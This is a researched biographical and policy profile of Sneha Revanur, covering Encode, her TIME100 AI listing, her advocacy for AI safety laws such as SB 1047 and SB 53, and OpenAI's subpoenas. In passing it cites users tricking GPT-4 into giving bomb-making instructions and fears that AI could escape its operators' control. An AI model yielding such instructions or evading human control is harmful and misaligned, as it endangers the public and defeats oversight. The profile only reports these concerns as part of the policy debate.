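# Sneha Revanur, the 2023 TIME100 AI list and her public role as a young voice on AI risk

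## How an 18-year-old came to be on TIME's first AI list

Sneha Revanur is an American campaigner on artificial intelligence (AI) policy. In July 2020, aged 15, she founded Encode Justice, a student group that has since become Encode, a US nonprofit that lobbies for AI regulation. On 7 September 2023, TIME magazine published its first list of the 100 most influential people in AI, the TIME100 AI. Revanur, then 18 and a student at Williams College in Massachusetts, was the youngest person on it.

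Many of the others on the list had a more obvious claim to a place because they ran AI companies or had done the research those companies depend on. Revanur had spent three years organising, had received a good deal of press coverage and had recently met the vice president of the United States.

### Encode Justice and Proposition 25

Encode Justice began as a campaign against Proposition 25, a November 2020 California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail, the system in which defendants pay to go free until trial, with risk-assessment software. Such software uses data from past cases to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date, based on facts such as age and arrest history. A judge then uses the estimate in deciding whom to release. Opponents objected to the data because, where police have arrested Black people more often, a program that counts arrests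 will tend to rate Black defendants as riskier.

Revanur's own worry came from a 2016 investigation of one such program by ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom. She told Dan Drollette, in *Interview with Sneha Revanur, “the Greta Thunberg of AI”*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in January 2024, that the program was twice as likely to wrongly predict that a Black defendant would reoffend as it was to make that mistake about a white one. This kind of software was the founding cause of Revanur's AI group, but Rachel Metz noted in *These high school students are fighting for ethical AI*, a CNN report from September 2021, that as far as anyone knew the American versions did not use AI.

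In a 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, Revanur recalled that she had expected society to hand more and more authority to AI and voters to eventually care about it. She saw the measure as an early case of that shift. In 2020 she feared that people would defer to systems that did not work well, and she came to fear very capable systems only later.

She recruited 15 other teenagers, most of whom she knew through school, and they held town halls, wrote opinion pieces, and phoned and texted voters. In November, voters rejected Proposition 25 by about 13 percent, according to *'An uprising'*, a 2021 Thomson Reuters Foundation article in The Christian Science Monitor. Two large organisations, Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), had also opposed the measure, so the result alone cannot show how many votes the students changed.

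Accounts of the founding differ by a few months. Metz and Encode's *Sneha Revanur*, her official biography, put it in the summer of 2020, before the vote. *Sneha Revanur ’26, founder of Encode Justice, advocates for youth voice in AI regulation*, in her college's student newspaper, The Williams Record, puts it after the vote. Revanur's account to Drollette fits both. She said that a campaign of 20 or 30 students came first, and that after the vote she turned it into a formal organisation with a wider remit, starting with facial recognition and surveillance.

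### Press and official attention before the list

By Revanur's count, the group had about 250 volunteers in more than 35 states and 25 countries when CNN reported on it in September 2021. They were working with the ACLU of Massachusetts against facial recognition in schools, and had spoken at a hearing in Minneapolis before that city barred its police from using the technology. Metz thought it might be the only youth group focused on the dangers of AI, so journalists and officials who wanted a young person's view of AI had very few people to call.

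The comparison with Greta Thunberg, the Swedish climate activist who also started at 15, dates from the same year. The Thomson Reuters Foundation's article opened with it, saying Revanur aimed to do for digital rights what Thunberg's movement had done for the climate.

Early in 2022, Encode Justice began talking to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which was drafting the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of nonbinding principles. When the project stalled during a change of leadership, the students lobbied senators, and an opinion piece in The Hill, written with Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, urged the nominee for OSTP director to revive it. OSTP released the blueprint later that year. Alondra Nelson, who had led the work there, told The Washington Post in 2023 that the group had brought the issues "to life", for instance by describing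 facial recognition cameras in school hallways (the article is reprinted on Encode Justice's *In the News* page). Her account is the best outside evidence of the group's usefulness before the TIME list, though she did not identify any passage of the blueprint that the students had changed.

Then ChatGPT made AI front-page news. On 1 May 2023 Revanur led ten youth organisations in sending an open letter to congressional leaders and OSTP. They asked for more young people on AI oversight and advisory boards and for better technical literacy in government. The Hindu later reported that they also wanted structures for auditing AI products and an independent regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. Revanur told Politico that her group had been "somewhat skeptical" about the risks of generative AI and that the letter marked a shift.

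Politico was the first to report the letter, in a newsletter headlined *Meet the Greta Thunberg of AI*, and the label has followed Revanur since. The headline was bolder than the article, in which the writer called her "the closest thing" the emerging movement had to its own Thunberg. The writer also noted that no youth movement on technology had matched the climate or gun-control campaigns, and that a "politely-worded letter" was a long way from their confrontations with politicians.

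Ten weeks later, Revanur attended a meeting in Vice President Kamala Harris's ceremonial office, early in the afternoon of July 12 (Gerren Keith Gaynor, *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of July 12, 2023*, 2023). The meeting was about the risks of AI and protecting the public from harm and discrimination, according to the White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting with Consumer Protection, Labor, and Civil Rights Leaders on AI* (2023). According to the Post, Harris had invited Revanur to speak, and Revanur called the occasion "a pretty significant turning point" for young people's standing in the field. She went further on social media, writing that no young person had ever before had a voice in federal AI policy, though her own work on the 2022 blueprint contradicts that.

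Nobody involved has publicly explained why Harris's staff chose her. The letter and the Politico article may have helped, as may the group's earlier dealings with OSTP, whose director, Arati Prabhakar, attended the meeting.

### How TIME chose its hundred

In *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI*, TIME's editor-in-chief, Sam Jacobs (2023), wrote that editors and reporters who knew the subject spent months taking recommendations from dozens of sources. The staff cut the resulting hundreds of nominations to 100 people and interviewed nearly all of them. According to TIME's press release (2023), the people it asked for recommendations included industry leaders. Jacobs did not name the recommenders, so it is unclear who recommended Revanur.

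Naina Bajekal, the executive editor in charge, said the magazine wanted industry leaders, outsiders "grappling with profound ethical questions" about the uses of AI, and innovators around the world applying it to social problems. A list with those aims needed campaigners, and Revanur fits among the outsiders.

MIT Media Lab's *Dr. Joy Buolamwini named to TIME's Most Influential People in AI 2023* (2023) gives the list's four categories as Leaders, Innovators, Shapers and Thinkers. Revanur was one of 27 Shapers, according to the full list in NRI Affairs, a news site for Indians abroad. The others included Nelson, Margrethe Vestager of the European Commission, two members of the US Congress, and policy executives from OpenAI and Google. Richard Mathenge, who organised content moderators in Kenya, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned for years that AI could wipe out humanity, were also Shapers.

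Both Jacobs and the press office used Revanur's age to show the list's breadth. They described a range from Revanur, at 18, to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology who had left Google that spring to speak about its dangers. TIME gave his age as 76, though he was 75 until that December. Revanur's youth was evidently part of her appeal to the magazine, although neither statement gives it as a reason for choosing her.

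Jacobs also disclosed a conflict of interest. TIME's owners, Marc and Lynne Benioff, had invested in AI start-ups, and so had Salesforce, the software company that Marc Benioff runs. The list included Clara Shih of Salesforce AI. Meta and Intel, which also had staff on the list, were to present TIME events on AI that autumn. These ties affect how far to trust the magazine's choice of executives, but they have little bearing on its choice of Revanur, whose student group had no shares.

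### What the profile credited her with

Each person on the list got a short profile, and Simmone Shah wrote Revanur's. It opens with Revanur noticing, as a first-year student, that her friends were using ChatGPT for everything from emails to professors to break-up texts. Shah argues that a generation so quick to take up the technology should have a say in the rules for it. Revanur said lawmakers had taken far too long to act on social media, and she saw that as a warning about AI.

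Shah's profile lists few achievements: the founding of Encode Justice and the campaign against Proposition 25, a membership of 800 in 30 countries, the open letter, and the meeting with Harris. Shah wrote that the group carried on after the measure's defeat, but did not say that the students had defeated it. The letter asked for inclusion in discussions and the Harris meeting was one such discussion, so both are evidence that Revanur had gained a hearing, though neither shows that policy changed. Shah also dated the letter, which went out on 1 May, to "this summer".

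In May, Politico reported 600 members in 30 countries, and soon after the letter The Williams Record reported 600 in 40 countries. By January 2024, the Bulletin's figure was 900. These figures need some caution because none of the articles explains what a student had to do to count as a member.

Revanur told Drollette that Encode Justice was "a product of the times" and would not have drawn so much attention without the explosion of interest in AI over the previous year: "We just jumped into the space at the exact right moment." The order of events supports her explanation, because demand for people who could talk about AI grew much faster than the group's record. Encode Justice had existed for almost three years before Politico's headline, and had already received some national coverage and contributed to a White House document. Within about four months of that headline, Revanur had met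 the vice president and joined TIME's list.

A place on such a list therefore shows that well-informed editors, after consulting others, judged someone prominent in that year's debate, but it does not measure influence. Jacobs described no scoring and no test of what any nominee had changed, and he called the result "in many ways a map of the relationships and power centers" behind AI. The list also dates quickly. TIME (2024) replaced 91 of the names for the second edition and consulted people from the first list to find the new ones.

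Gizmodo complained that chief executives made up most of the first list, "43 in all". That overstates the case, because TIME's figure of 43 also included founders and co-founders, and it is less than half of the list. Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher on the list, said she was honoured to appear with friends and colleagues, but that she was also listed with "some of the worst people". People of Color in Tech's *TIME100 AI Spotlights Diverse Leaders In AI Influencers List* (2023) quotes her adding, "May their influence wane." Gizmodo and Gebru both treated inclusion as a sign of power or visibility, which is a fairer reading than treating it as a prize.

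### Errors in later accounts

Several later accounts overstate the honour or get it wrong, most often by dropping the words "in AI". The Hindu and the Bulletin's introduction to Drollette's interview both put Revanur on TIME's list of the 100 most influential people. That describes the TIME100, the magazine's older and much better known list, which covers every field, and not the AI list she was on.

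NRI Affairs made a more serious mistake by reversing cause and effect. It reported that Harris invited Revanur to the White House "following her recognition" by TIME. The meeting took place on 12 July, eight weeks before the list came out, and was one of the achievements that Shah cited.

Revanur was the youngest person on the 2023 list, but the 2024 list included Francesca Mani, who was 15. The day after the 2023 list was published, a wire story in Lokmat Times, *Time magazine’s 1st-ever top 100 AI list honours Indian talent* (2023), said Revanur was "often called" the Greta Thunberg of AI. The nickname was then four months old and came from a single headline.

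TIME's cover was a group illustration of 28 people from the list, and Revanur was most likely one of them. She wrote that September that she had ended up "on the cover of Time", and the news site Semafor wrote, in an interview that Encode has reposted, that her campaigning had taken her to "the cover of Time magazine". TIME's press release names Altman, Hassabis and the Amodeis among those pictured, and Karen Rouse of Princeton University adds Musk, Nelson, the musician Grimes and two Princeton computer scientists, but neither mentions Revanur.

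## What she said in interviews, opinion pieces and speeches

Over the next three years Revanur put her case to members of Congress, conference audiences and magazine readers. At first much of it concerned what older people owed her generation. By May 2026 she was talking mostly about what very capable AI might do and how to get laws on it passed.

### From a letter to Congress to AI 2030

Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute sent *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023) to Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer and seven other members of Congress on 25 October, seven weeks after TIME published its list. The institute, a nonprofit, had called that March for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The two groups asked for a federal licensing system under which a developer could not release an advanced model until it had shown that the model was safe and fair and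 that its likely benefits outweighed its risks. Evaluators would check for discrimination, manipulation, loss of human control and help with making weapons of mass destruction. This was a far more demanding proposal than the seats on advisory boards that Revanur had sought in her May letter. It also went further than SB 53, the law California eventually adopted, under which companies publish safety frameworks but do not need permission to release a model.

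The next day, at The Washington Post's Futurist Summit, Revanur criticised the "infighting" among AI experts over whether to worry about present harms or future disasters.

Her interview with Drollette appeared in the Bulletin in January 2024, the month she also went to Davos. She warned that people could "lose meaningful human control of AI systems" and that the costs could be "unrecoverable", but said AI could still be a force for good if governments set rules quickly. In February she told The Ink (2024), in *Meet the college student trying to protect you from an "A.I. Chernobyl"*, that much of the danger came from AI amplifying what people already did, as when dishonest politicians use it to spread more lies. She said other dangers, such as instructions for making biological weapons, were new.

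In Mozilla's 2024 interview *Sneha Revanur on empowering youth voices in AI*, Revanur put deepfakes and disinformation first among her priorities because countries with half the world's population were holding elections that year. She mentioned catastrophic risk last, after autonomous weapons, bias and job losses.

Revanur set out what she wanted most fully in *AI 2030* (Revanur, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), an agenda of 22 recommendations that Encode Justice released on 16 May 2024, days before governments met in Seoul for a summit on AI. She and her colleagues asked companies to label AI-generated content and let users opt out of built-in chatbots. They asked governments to require independent audits for discrimination, set up a global retraining fund and ban fully autonomous offensive weapons. They also wanted a global authority to set and enforce safety standards, and a research institute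 modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

At the launch, Revanur, who was about to vote for the first time, worried about going to the polls "with so much disinformation swirling around", according to a Washington Post report that Encode has reposted. Three weeks later, she admitted in a Semafor interview, *What Gen Z wants from AI policymakers* (Quach, 2024), that the global authority would take years to create and would meet "plenty of international pushback". Her colleague Adam Billen thought labels on AI-generated content and rules for political advertising were closer to happening.

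Sunny Gandhi, Encode Justice's vice president of political affairs and one of the agenda's five authors, wrote a long defence of the agenda in Fortune (2024). It presents the group's argument but is not Revanur's own writing.

By September the group had shifted its focus to one bill, SB 1047. Revanur wrote an article about it with Jason George, a *Grey's Anatomy* actor who had helped negotiate his union's contract terms on AI. *Governor Newsom's Chance to Lead on AI Safety* urged Newsom to sign the bill, but he vetoed it. In December 2024 the BBC put Revanur on its 100 Women list.

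### How ChatGPT changed her mind

Revanur gave her fullest explanation of why she came to fear catastrophic risk in an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded over two days in May 2026. At the time of Proposition 25, she worried that people would overestimate AI that "wouldn't be good enough". She now fears that society is "greatly underestimating and underpreparing for" what AI can do.

In both cases people hand authority to machines, but the remedies differ. People can fix a bad program or stop using it. An audit showing that a very capable program works well is much less reassuring, because the same ability might help someone build a weapon or let the program escape its operators' control.

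Friends who knew about Revanur's campaigning had tried to reason with her, but no argument persuaded her. Then ChatGPT came out during her first year at college, and using such programs every day left her "humbled" by how dismissive she had been. She decided that to avoid being caught out again, she would have to accept an "initially uncomfortable degree of extrapolation and imagination".

In May 2023 she had given Politico a different reason for her change of view, a New York Times article from that February about a manipulative chatbot. The two accounts are compatible, and either way her view was changing months before TIME chose her. The recognition cannot explain the change, though it did bring her new view a larger audience.

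At the event where Revanur had complained of infighting, someone pointed out the obvious weakness of extrapolating from a chatbot. According to The Washington Post's *The Futurist Summit* (2023), a participant in a session with Meredith Whittaker and Frances Haugen, two well-known critics of the technology industry, called ChatGPT "a very expensive advertisement". The speaker said people were making all kinds of predictions from a "simulated experience with a bot". AI has since become far more capable than that remark suggested it would, so Revanur's guess about capabilities has held up better. But having used ChatGPT is little help in judging how likely those capabilities are to cause a catastrophe.

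### The claim of those who will inherit AI

Revanur argues that young people should be included because they will live longest with AI's effects. In the South China Morning Post's *Student AI activists at Encode Justice release 22 goals for 2030*, she said world leaders had "a particular duty to us" because her generation would inherit those effects.

The premise that young people will live longest with AI is hard to dispute, but it supports less than Revanur needs. The United Nations introduced a youth summit on AI with almost the same argument, except that it referred to both "opportunities and risks". If having more years ahead entitles people to a say, that includes young people who are enthusiastic about AI. Fortune (2025) reported that Kiara Nirghin, the 24-year-old co-founder of an AI company, told a conference that her generation was "growing up fluent in AI". By this argument, Nirghin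 has as strong a claim to a say as Revanur, and a ten-year-old has a stronger one. The argument is also somewhat weaker if a catastrophe could come within a few years, since people of every age would then have good reason to worry.

Officials more often objected that young campaigners lacked expertise. Revanur told the South China Morning Post that members had faced "age bias", and Gandhi wrote that people often called youth activists naive for demanding ambitious action. Revanur replied, in a 2023 Washington Post report reprinted on Encode's *In the News* page, that policymakers put too much weight on doctorates and years in Congress and too little on "the credential of lived experience".

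That is a good answer when the subject is surveillance in schools, or the chatbot that Snapchat pinned to the top of its users' screens, which she told Mozilla had disturbed her friends, but being 19 doesn't help in judging whether a model could assist someone in making a pathogen. By 2026 she was giving a different answer that did not depend on age. She told 80,000 Hours that negotiations need "high-context advocates", people who know AI safety in detail, and credited them with improving the final text of SB 53.

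### Regulating before the harm is clear

Revanur had told TIME that social media was a warning about acting late. In their piece for Newsom, she and George wrote of social media that "by the time its harms were well-understood, it was too late", because the platforms were entrenched. They wanted California to require testing and safeguards for the most powerful models before a disaster, much as carmakers test electric batteries for explosions before selling the cars. The same month, in *How Harris can regulate A.I.* (The Ink, 2024), she argued that Democrats had let a few technology companies grow too powerful in the 2000s and 2010s, and that those companies could soon control the making of AI-generated content as well as its distribution.

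Researchers are less sure about social media's harms than she and George were. The Post reported in 2023 that the American Psychological Association and the US Surgeon General had found mixed effects, including some benefits for young users, and had called for more research. This weakens the comparison, although one could answer that waiting for researchers to agree allowed the platforms to become entrenched.

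The industry objected that early rules do damage of their own. Fortune (2023) quoted Muddu Sudhakar, chief executive of the AI company Aisera, who warned that "heavy handed regulations" would make the United States lose its lead. It also reported the common argument that regulation favours the biggest companies. According to DIGITIMES, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused rivals of exaggerating existential risk "to perform a regulatory capture", meaning to get rules that suited them.

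Gandhi's answer in Fortune was weak. He called the worry about capture understandable and said there was "no legitimate alternative", but he also wrote that AI moves too fast for traditional regulation, which a critic could use against him. The fight over SB 1047 offered a better reply. The bill imposed duties on the developers of the most powerful models, and Google, Meta and OpenAI resisted it, according to *Newsom vetoes landmark AI safety bill backed by Californians*, a Guardian opinion piece by a supporter of the bill. Companies that had designed the rules to benefit themselves would hardly have fought them. Revanur and George also pointed out that developers had already voluntarily promised many of the same tests.

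In early 2024 Revanur said she did not want politicians to wait for "an A.I. Chernobyl". In 2026 she told 80,000 Hours that politics was "all about sequencing" and that campaigners could make things worse by being "too aggressive too soon". SB 1047, she said, might have had some of that effect. She still hoped to build support without a disaster, but she thought that the federal government "really responds in times of crisis" and that many advocates expected some kind of warning shot, perhaps a disruptive cyberattack, to come first.

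### Present harms and catastrophic risk

The letter to Congress contains her most direct statement on whether the two kinds of risk compete. Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute rejected "the false choice" between them and wrote that AI governance "is not zero-sum".

Many people in the field disagreed, and the choice of co-author did not help. TIME reported that when the institute published its pause letter, progressives in AI complained that talk of an apocalypse distracted from the harm companies were already doing. An essay in Schneier on Security (2023) borrowed the technology historian David C. Brock's term for such fears, "wishful worries", meaning problems it would be nice to have compared with "the actual agonies of the present". Before the British government's AI summit that November, Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, said he would push the discussion towards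 "practical, near-term harms".

Revanur's best reply is the design of the licensing scheme, under which one regulator with the power to refuse a licence could test the same model for racial bias and for help with weapons. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, computer scientists who warn of catastrophe, signed *AI 2030*, and so did Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher. This suggests that the camps could agree on something, but the 22 requests were easy to agree on because signing committed nobody to an order of priority.

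The evidence for the larger risk was also thin at that stage. The same two examples recur in the letter, the Bulletin interview, the February interview with The Ink and *AI 2030*. Users had tricked GPT-4 into giving bomb-making instructions, and drug-discovery software had designed tens of thousands of lethal chemicals. Both were causes for concern, but neither came close to a catastrophe, since someone would still have to make a weapon and deliver it.

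One law can address both catastrophic risks and nearer problems, but campaigners and politicians have limited time, and Revanur's remarks show them choosing between the two. She told Mozilla that her group wanted to take on every issue and was finding that harder as it grew. In the piece with George she praised new laws protecting performers' likenesses, then said they were not designed for the severe risks that SB 1047 addressed. In 2026 she said that candidates with good plans for both catastrophic risk and nearer problems such as job losses had been "hard to find so far". She also saw catastrophic risks competing with one another for attention. After the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model, officials were thinking so much about cyberattacks that, in her view, they were neglecting easy steps against biological weapons.

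### Whom she speaks for

In 2023 and 2024 Encode Justice claimed to represent many more people than its own members. The letter to Congress said that its nearly 900 members represented "a generation", and *AI 2030* said that a thousand members, all under 25, represented "millions of young people across the globe".

Quach asked how the group knew what so many people wanted. Revanur acknowledged that young people's circumstances vary widely, and that internet access is a more pressing problem in some countries. She said the group did its best to learn their views through workshops in high school and college classrooms, where it asked students how they used AI and how they felt about it. Workshops are a reasonable way to hear stories and spot new problems, but they measure opinion poorly because the people asking the questions are also campaigners trying to raise awareness, and the classes that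 host them are not a random sample.

Other young activists disagreed about children's online safety bills, which some youth groups supported and the digital rights group Fight for the Future opposed. Discussing the bills in the Post's 2023 report, Sarah Philips, then a 25-year-old organiser at Fight for the Future, said that young people's views should not be treated as a "monolith".

More recent evidence shows that young people use AI heavily and worry about it a good deal. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *The Future According to Gen Z* (2026), which introduces a February podcast with Revanur, reported that half of American teenagers regularly interacted with an "AI companion". It also described a generation anxious about job security, leaving their thinking to machines and AI's energy use. Revanur fits the pattern, and told Mozilla that she used ChatGPT "pretty actively".

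The worry about jobs has some basis. Unemployment among recent US graduates reached 5.7% at the end of 2025, above the national rate, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also cited a Harvard working paper covering 62 million workers, in which junior hiring fell by nearly 8% within six quarters at companies that had adopted AI. But someone can use AI daily and fear for their career without having an opinion on licensing or developers' liability, so these figures do not show that young people support Encode's policies.

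A consultation on AI governance that drew more than 1,100 children from 49 countries is a better model for finding out what children think. Save the Children described it as one of the largest of its kind. Encode Justice had about as many members in 2024, but they had joined a campaign, while the consultation's organisers, who included the UN Human Rights Office, had set out to collect children's opinions.

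In its statement on the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Encode was still calling itself "the leading global youth voice" on AI safeguards. By May 2026 Revanur had dropped the idea, telling 80,000 Hours that it was "almost impossible" for her to claim to be "the voice of the people" because views on AI are so diverse and often half-formed. She said the group's earlier structure had not made such a claim true either. She was speaking of the public as a whole, but the point applies equally to young people. Her answer was more candid than the one she gave Quach, and it counts against the wording of *AI 2030*, which she co-wrote.

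She also gave a practical reason for the change. Unpaid high school and college volunteers could make a burst of calls to members of Congress or turn out in a particular state, but the network was very hard to build and seldom produced the political results she wanted. Encode now brings together groups that already have their own positions, including conservative family organisations, mothers whose children died after using AI companions, Nashville singers and Hollywood actors. They have worked together mainly to stop Congress from overriding state AI laws. Revanur said she would rather let these people tell their own stories than claim to be their ambassador.

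Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, suggested that an alliance this broad might back only what everyone could accept. Revanur called the concern fair, but replied that people with different goals unite more easily against a common opponent than behind a common plan, and that Encode keeps firm limits on what it will support. Its general counsel, for example, checks partners' child safety bills for threats to free speech. Her first point is partly a concession, because groups that work together to block a bad federal law may still disagree about whether to support a good one.

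The coalition also only partly resolves the question of representation. A bereaved mother has the right to speak about her own child, and her account is credible without a poll. But Encode decides which groups to approach, and few of those Revanur named are made up of young people, on whose behalf she first asked for a seat.

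## What the attention did for Encode's standing with lawmakers and companies

TIME honoured Revanur as an individual, but legislators negotiate with organisations. For the listing to help Encode in Sacramento, the group had to use it as a credential, the credential had to bring Revanur invitations, and the invitations had to lead to a part in writing laws. Encode's biographies document the first step and legislative records document the last, but the connection between them is mostly inference from dates.

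### The TIME honour as a credential

Encode Justice had other credentials to cite before the TIME list. Its biography of Revanur for the 2024 South by Southwest festival mentions press profiles and the Harris meeting but not TIME. It calls her an 18-year-old "rising sophomore", so the group probably wrote it in the summer of 2023. She was probably seeking a place on a big conference programme before TIME published the list, though the festival may have accepted her afterwards.

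In 2024, Encode listed four distinctions for Revanur: youngest participant at that year's World Economic Forum in Davos, youngest person on TIME's list, youngest guest at Harris's meeting and youngest of Mozilla's 25 "rising stars". In 2025, Encode kept all four and added her place on Forbes's 30 Under 30. By 2026, it listed only the TIME distinction, as did a biography for an Aspen Digital event that year.

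Encode has not explained the cut. Claims about being the "youngest" suit a student movement better than a lobbying group staffed by lawyers and policy specialists, and a meeting with a Democratic vice president is awkward to advertise to conservative allies. Mentioning TIME has neither drawback. The 2026 version also gives a new account of the founding, in which Revanur started the group when she realised that advocacy would be crucial to "making AI go well", which fits her present views better than it fits a campaign about bail software.

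The Davos invitation came four months after the TIME list, so it is the most likely of these distinctions to have resulted partly from the list. But the "Greta Thunberg of AI" headline and the Harris meeting were also recent, and any of the three could have drawn an organiser's attention.

Encode's reported membership rose from 600 in May 2023 to 700 in the festival biography and 1,200 in a biography for a 2024 peace forum in Normandy. Journalists repeated such figures. American Kahani's *AI With a Cause*, for example, used the "over a thousand" from the group's own agenda. All these numbers came from Encode. They may well reflect real growth, and the publicity may have brought in recruits, but they are poor evidence of influence over legislation. In October 2025, after two years of negotiating in Sacramento, Encode had three full-time employees.

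### A place in the negotiations over SB 1047

In California, an outside organisation can co-sponsor a bill, which means it formally backs the bill and helps negotiate the text. *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, a California Senate analysis for the Judiciary Committee, lists the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice as co-sponsors. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that Encode Justice was "in the room" for many of the negotiations, and that organisations in other states seldom get so close.

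Revanur testified on the bill before the State Senate in April 2024. In a post about her testimony, which American Kahani reproduced, she introduced herself as "a 19-year-old from San José" and did not mention TIME. Encode co-sponsored the bill, so it had good reason to have her testify whether or not the senators knew about the TIME list.

Scott Wiener, the San Francisco senator who wrote SB 1047, traces the idea to a series of dinners and salons. In *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, he recalled that people from AI laboratories and start-ups told him there that they were uneasy about relying on companies' non-binding pledges. He published an outline at the end of the 2023 session, about when TIME's list came out, and introduced the full bill early in 2024. The dinners came before the outline, so the listing cannot have started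 the bill and at most made Encode Justice a more attractive partner.

Experienced staff are at least as good an explanation for Encode's standing as Revanur's fame. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who joined in 2024 and became general counsel, had worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the other co-sponsors. Seve Christian, the lead legislative staffer on SB 53, later became Encode's director of California policy. Revanur's fame was probably more useful in gathering allies, since people outside AI policy would have been more likely to recognise TIME's name than Encode's. She said the group had coordinated letters supporting SB 1047 from labour unions and Hollywood actors, and she wrote her appeal to Newsom with an actor.

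The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom's veto meant that all this work had not yet produced a law.

### What Encode won in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to recommend a different approach. Wiener introduced SB 53 with what he considered the two least controversial parts of the old bill, a public computing cluster and protections for whistleblowers. The Senate passed this version, which was much narrower than the eventual law, 37 to 0 in May 2025 (California Legislature, *SB 53* floor analysis). In July Wiener added transparency duties based on the experts' report. Encode, which co-sponsored the bill with Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, welcomed the additions (Encode, 2025). The Assembly passed the bill 45 to 7 in September, and Newsom signed it on 29 September (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's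 world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

Revanur's most specific claim is that Encode preserved the law's coverage of models that companies use only internally. A developer can use a powerful model for its own research long before selling it, and a law that covered only released models would miss the risks of that period. She says industry lobbyists wanted to remove this coverage, and that it survived primarily because Encode and its allies negotiated "really hard". Employees can now use a secure channel to warn the state about dangers from internal use.

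Official documents support the claim about the outcome, with a qualification. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that late amendments removed risk assessments for internally used models from the public disclosure requirements. Developers must instead send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential, so the state still receives this risk information but the public does not. The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The evidence for who preserved the state's access is Revanur's word, which is plausible because her organisation took part in the talks, but a co-sponsor could be expected to say the same.

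Qureshi put it to Revanur that some law might have passed without Encode, since SB 53 was weaker than SB 1047 and passed after new reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 had alarmed people. Revanur called these "fair critiques" and agreed that there was already anxiety in Sacramento. "This wasn't an against-all-odds victory," she said. She also conceded that the sponsors had bargained away independent audits, which she considered central to the original bill.

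Revanur replied that the first bill had made the second possible. The fight over SB 1047 had built a coalition, familiarised legislators with the subject and given Encode a working relationship with Wiener's office. It had also led Newsom to convene the experts whose recommendations became the core of SB 53. Wiener's account supports this connection, since he reused two parts of SB 1047 and waited for the experts' report before adding more. But he also described the bills as different in kind. SB 1047 would have exposed developers to liability if they skipped safety testing, while SB 53 mainly makes them disclose what they do. The sceptic is right that a disclosure bill was easier to pass. Revanur is also right about the groundwork, but the credit for it belongs to everyone who worked on SB 1047, and Encode's share is unclear.

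Several of those people had more power than Encode did. Revanur credited Wiener with most of the decisions. Encode told CalMatters that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments (*Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*). *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025), from fellow co-sponsor Economic Security California Action, credited the campaign to Wiener and all three groups. Within Encode, Calvin, who leads its state policy, and Adam Billen did much of the work. Billen's official biography credits him with helping to advance both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

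The claim that Encode helped pass New York's RAISE Act rests mainly on Encode's own account, because it had no formal role there like the co-sponsorship shown in California's records. Revanur credits the law's sponsors, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, and says California's example made Encode's job in New York easier.

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and New York has already opened registration for the large developers the act covers (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois has since gone further than either state by requiring independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). Revanur cites the Illinois law in response to the worry that SB 53 set too low a standard. A federal bill may be a greater threat to the state laws. It would copy much of the framework of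 SB 53 and the RAISE Act while permanently overriding the states, according to the newsletter writer thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*.

### OpenAI's subpoena

Encode drew attention again two years after TIME's list, in a dispute with OpenAI. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, had sued the company over its plan to restructure as a for-profit business. Encode supported some of his arguments in an amicus brief, a submission from someone who is not a party to the case. Encode was also campaigning publicly against the restructuring and negotiating SB 53.

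Krietzberg (2025) reports in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* that OpenAI served two subpoenas in early August 2025, one addressed to Encode and one to Calvin personally. A sheriff's deputy brought Calvin's to his home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. SB 53 was then in its last weeks before the legislature.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later published the nine requests for documents. *OpenAI #15*, by thezvi, reproduced them with Kwon's replies and a commentary very hostile to the company. Several requests concerned whether Musk had helped form Encode, funded it or coordinated with it. Two also covered contacts with Meta, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, and the Future of Life Institute, Encode's partner in the 2023 letter to Congress. OpenAI also requested the identity of every funder, with the date and amount of each contribution, and all documents and communications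 about SB 53 or OpenAI's governance.

OpenAI said it needed to know who was behind its critics. Its lawyer Ann O'Leary accused the groups of dodging the question of "who is really funding them" (The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*). Kwon wrote that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding and that its siding with Musk raised "legitimate questions". He described such subpoenas as a routine step in litigation and the word "all" as standard language that lawyers on each side then narrow. He added that deputies often work part-time delivering legal papers, and that someone had phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time.

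OpenAI was fighting Musk in court and had an understandable interest in whether he was paying for a brief against it. Calvin said that Musk was not, and that nobody at Encode had ever spoken to him. But that interest does not explain why OpenAI demanded every message about a state bill. Michael Page, a former litigator who had also worked at OpenAI, pointed out that the brief contained information about its funding. He added that OpenAI had subpoenaed three other critical groups that had filed no brief. In another case, OpenAI suspected a link to Musk because the head of a critical group lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The elderly couple behind the company had used the street's old name.

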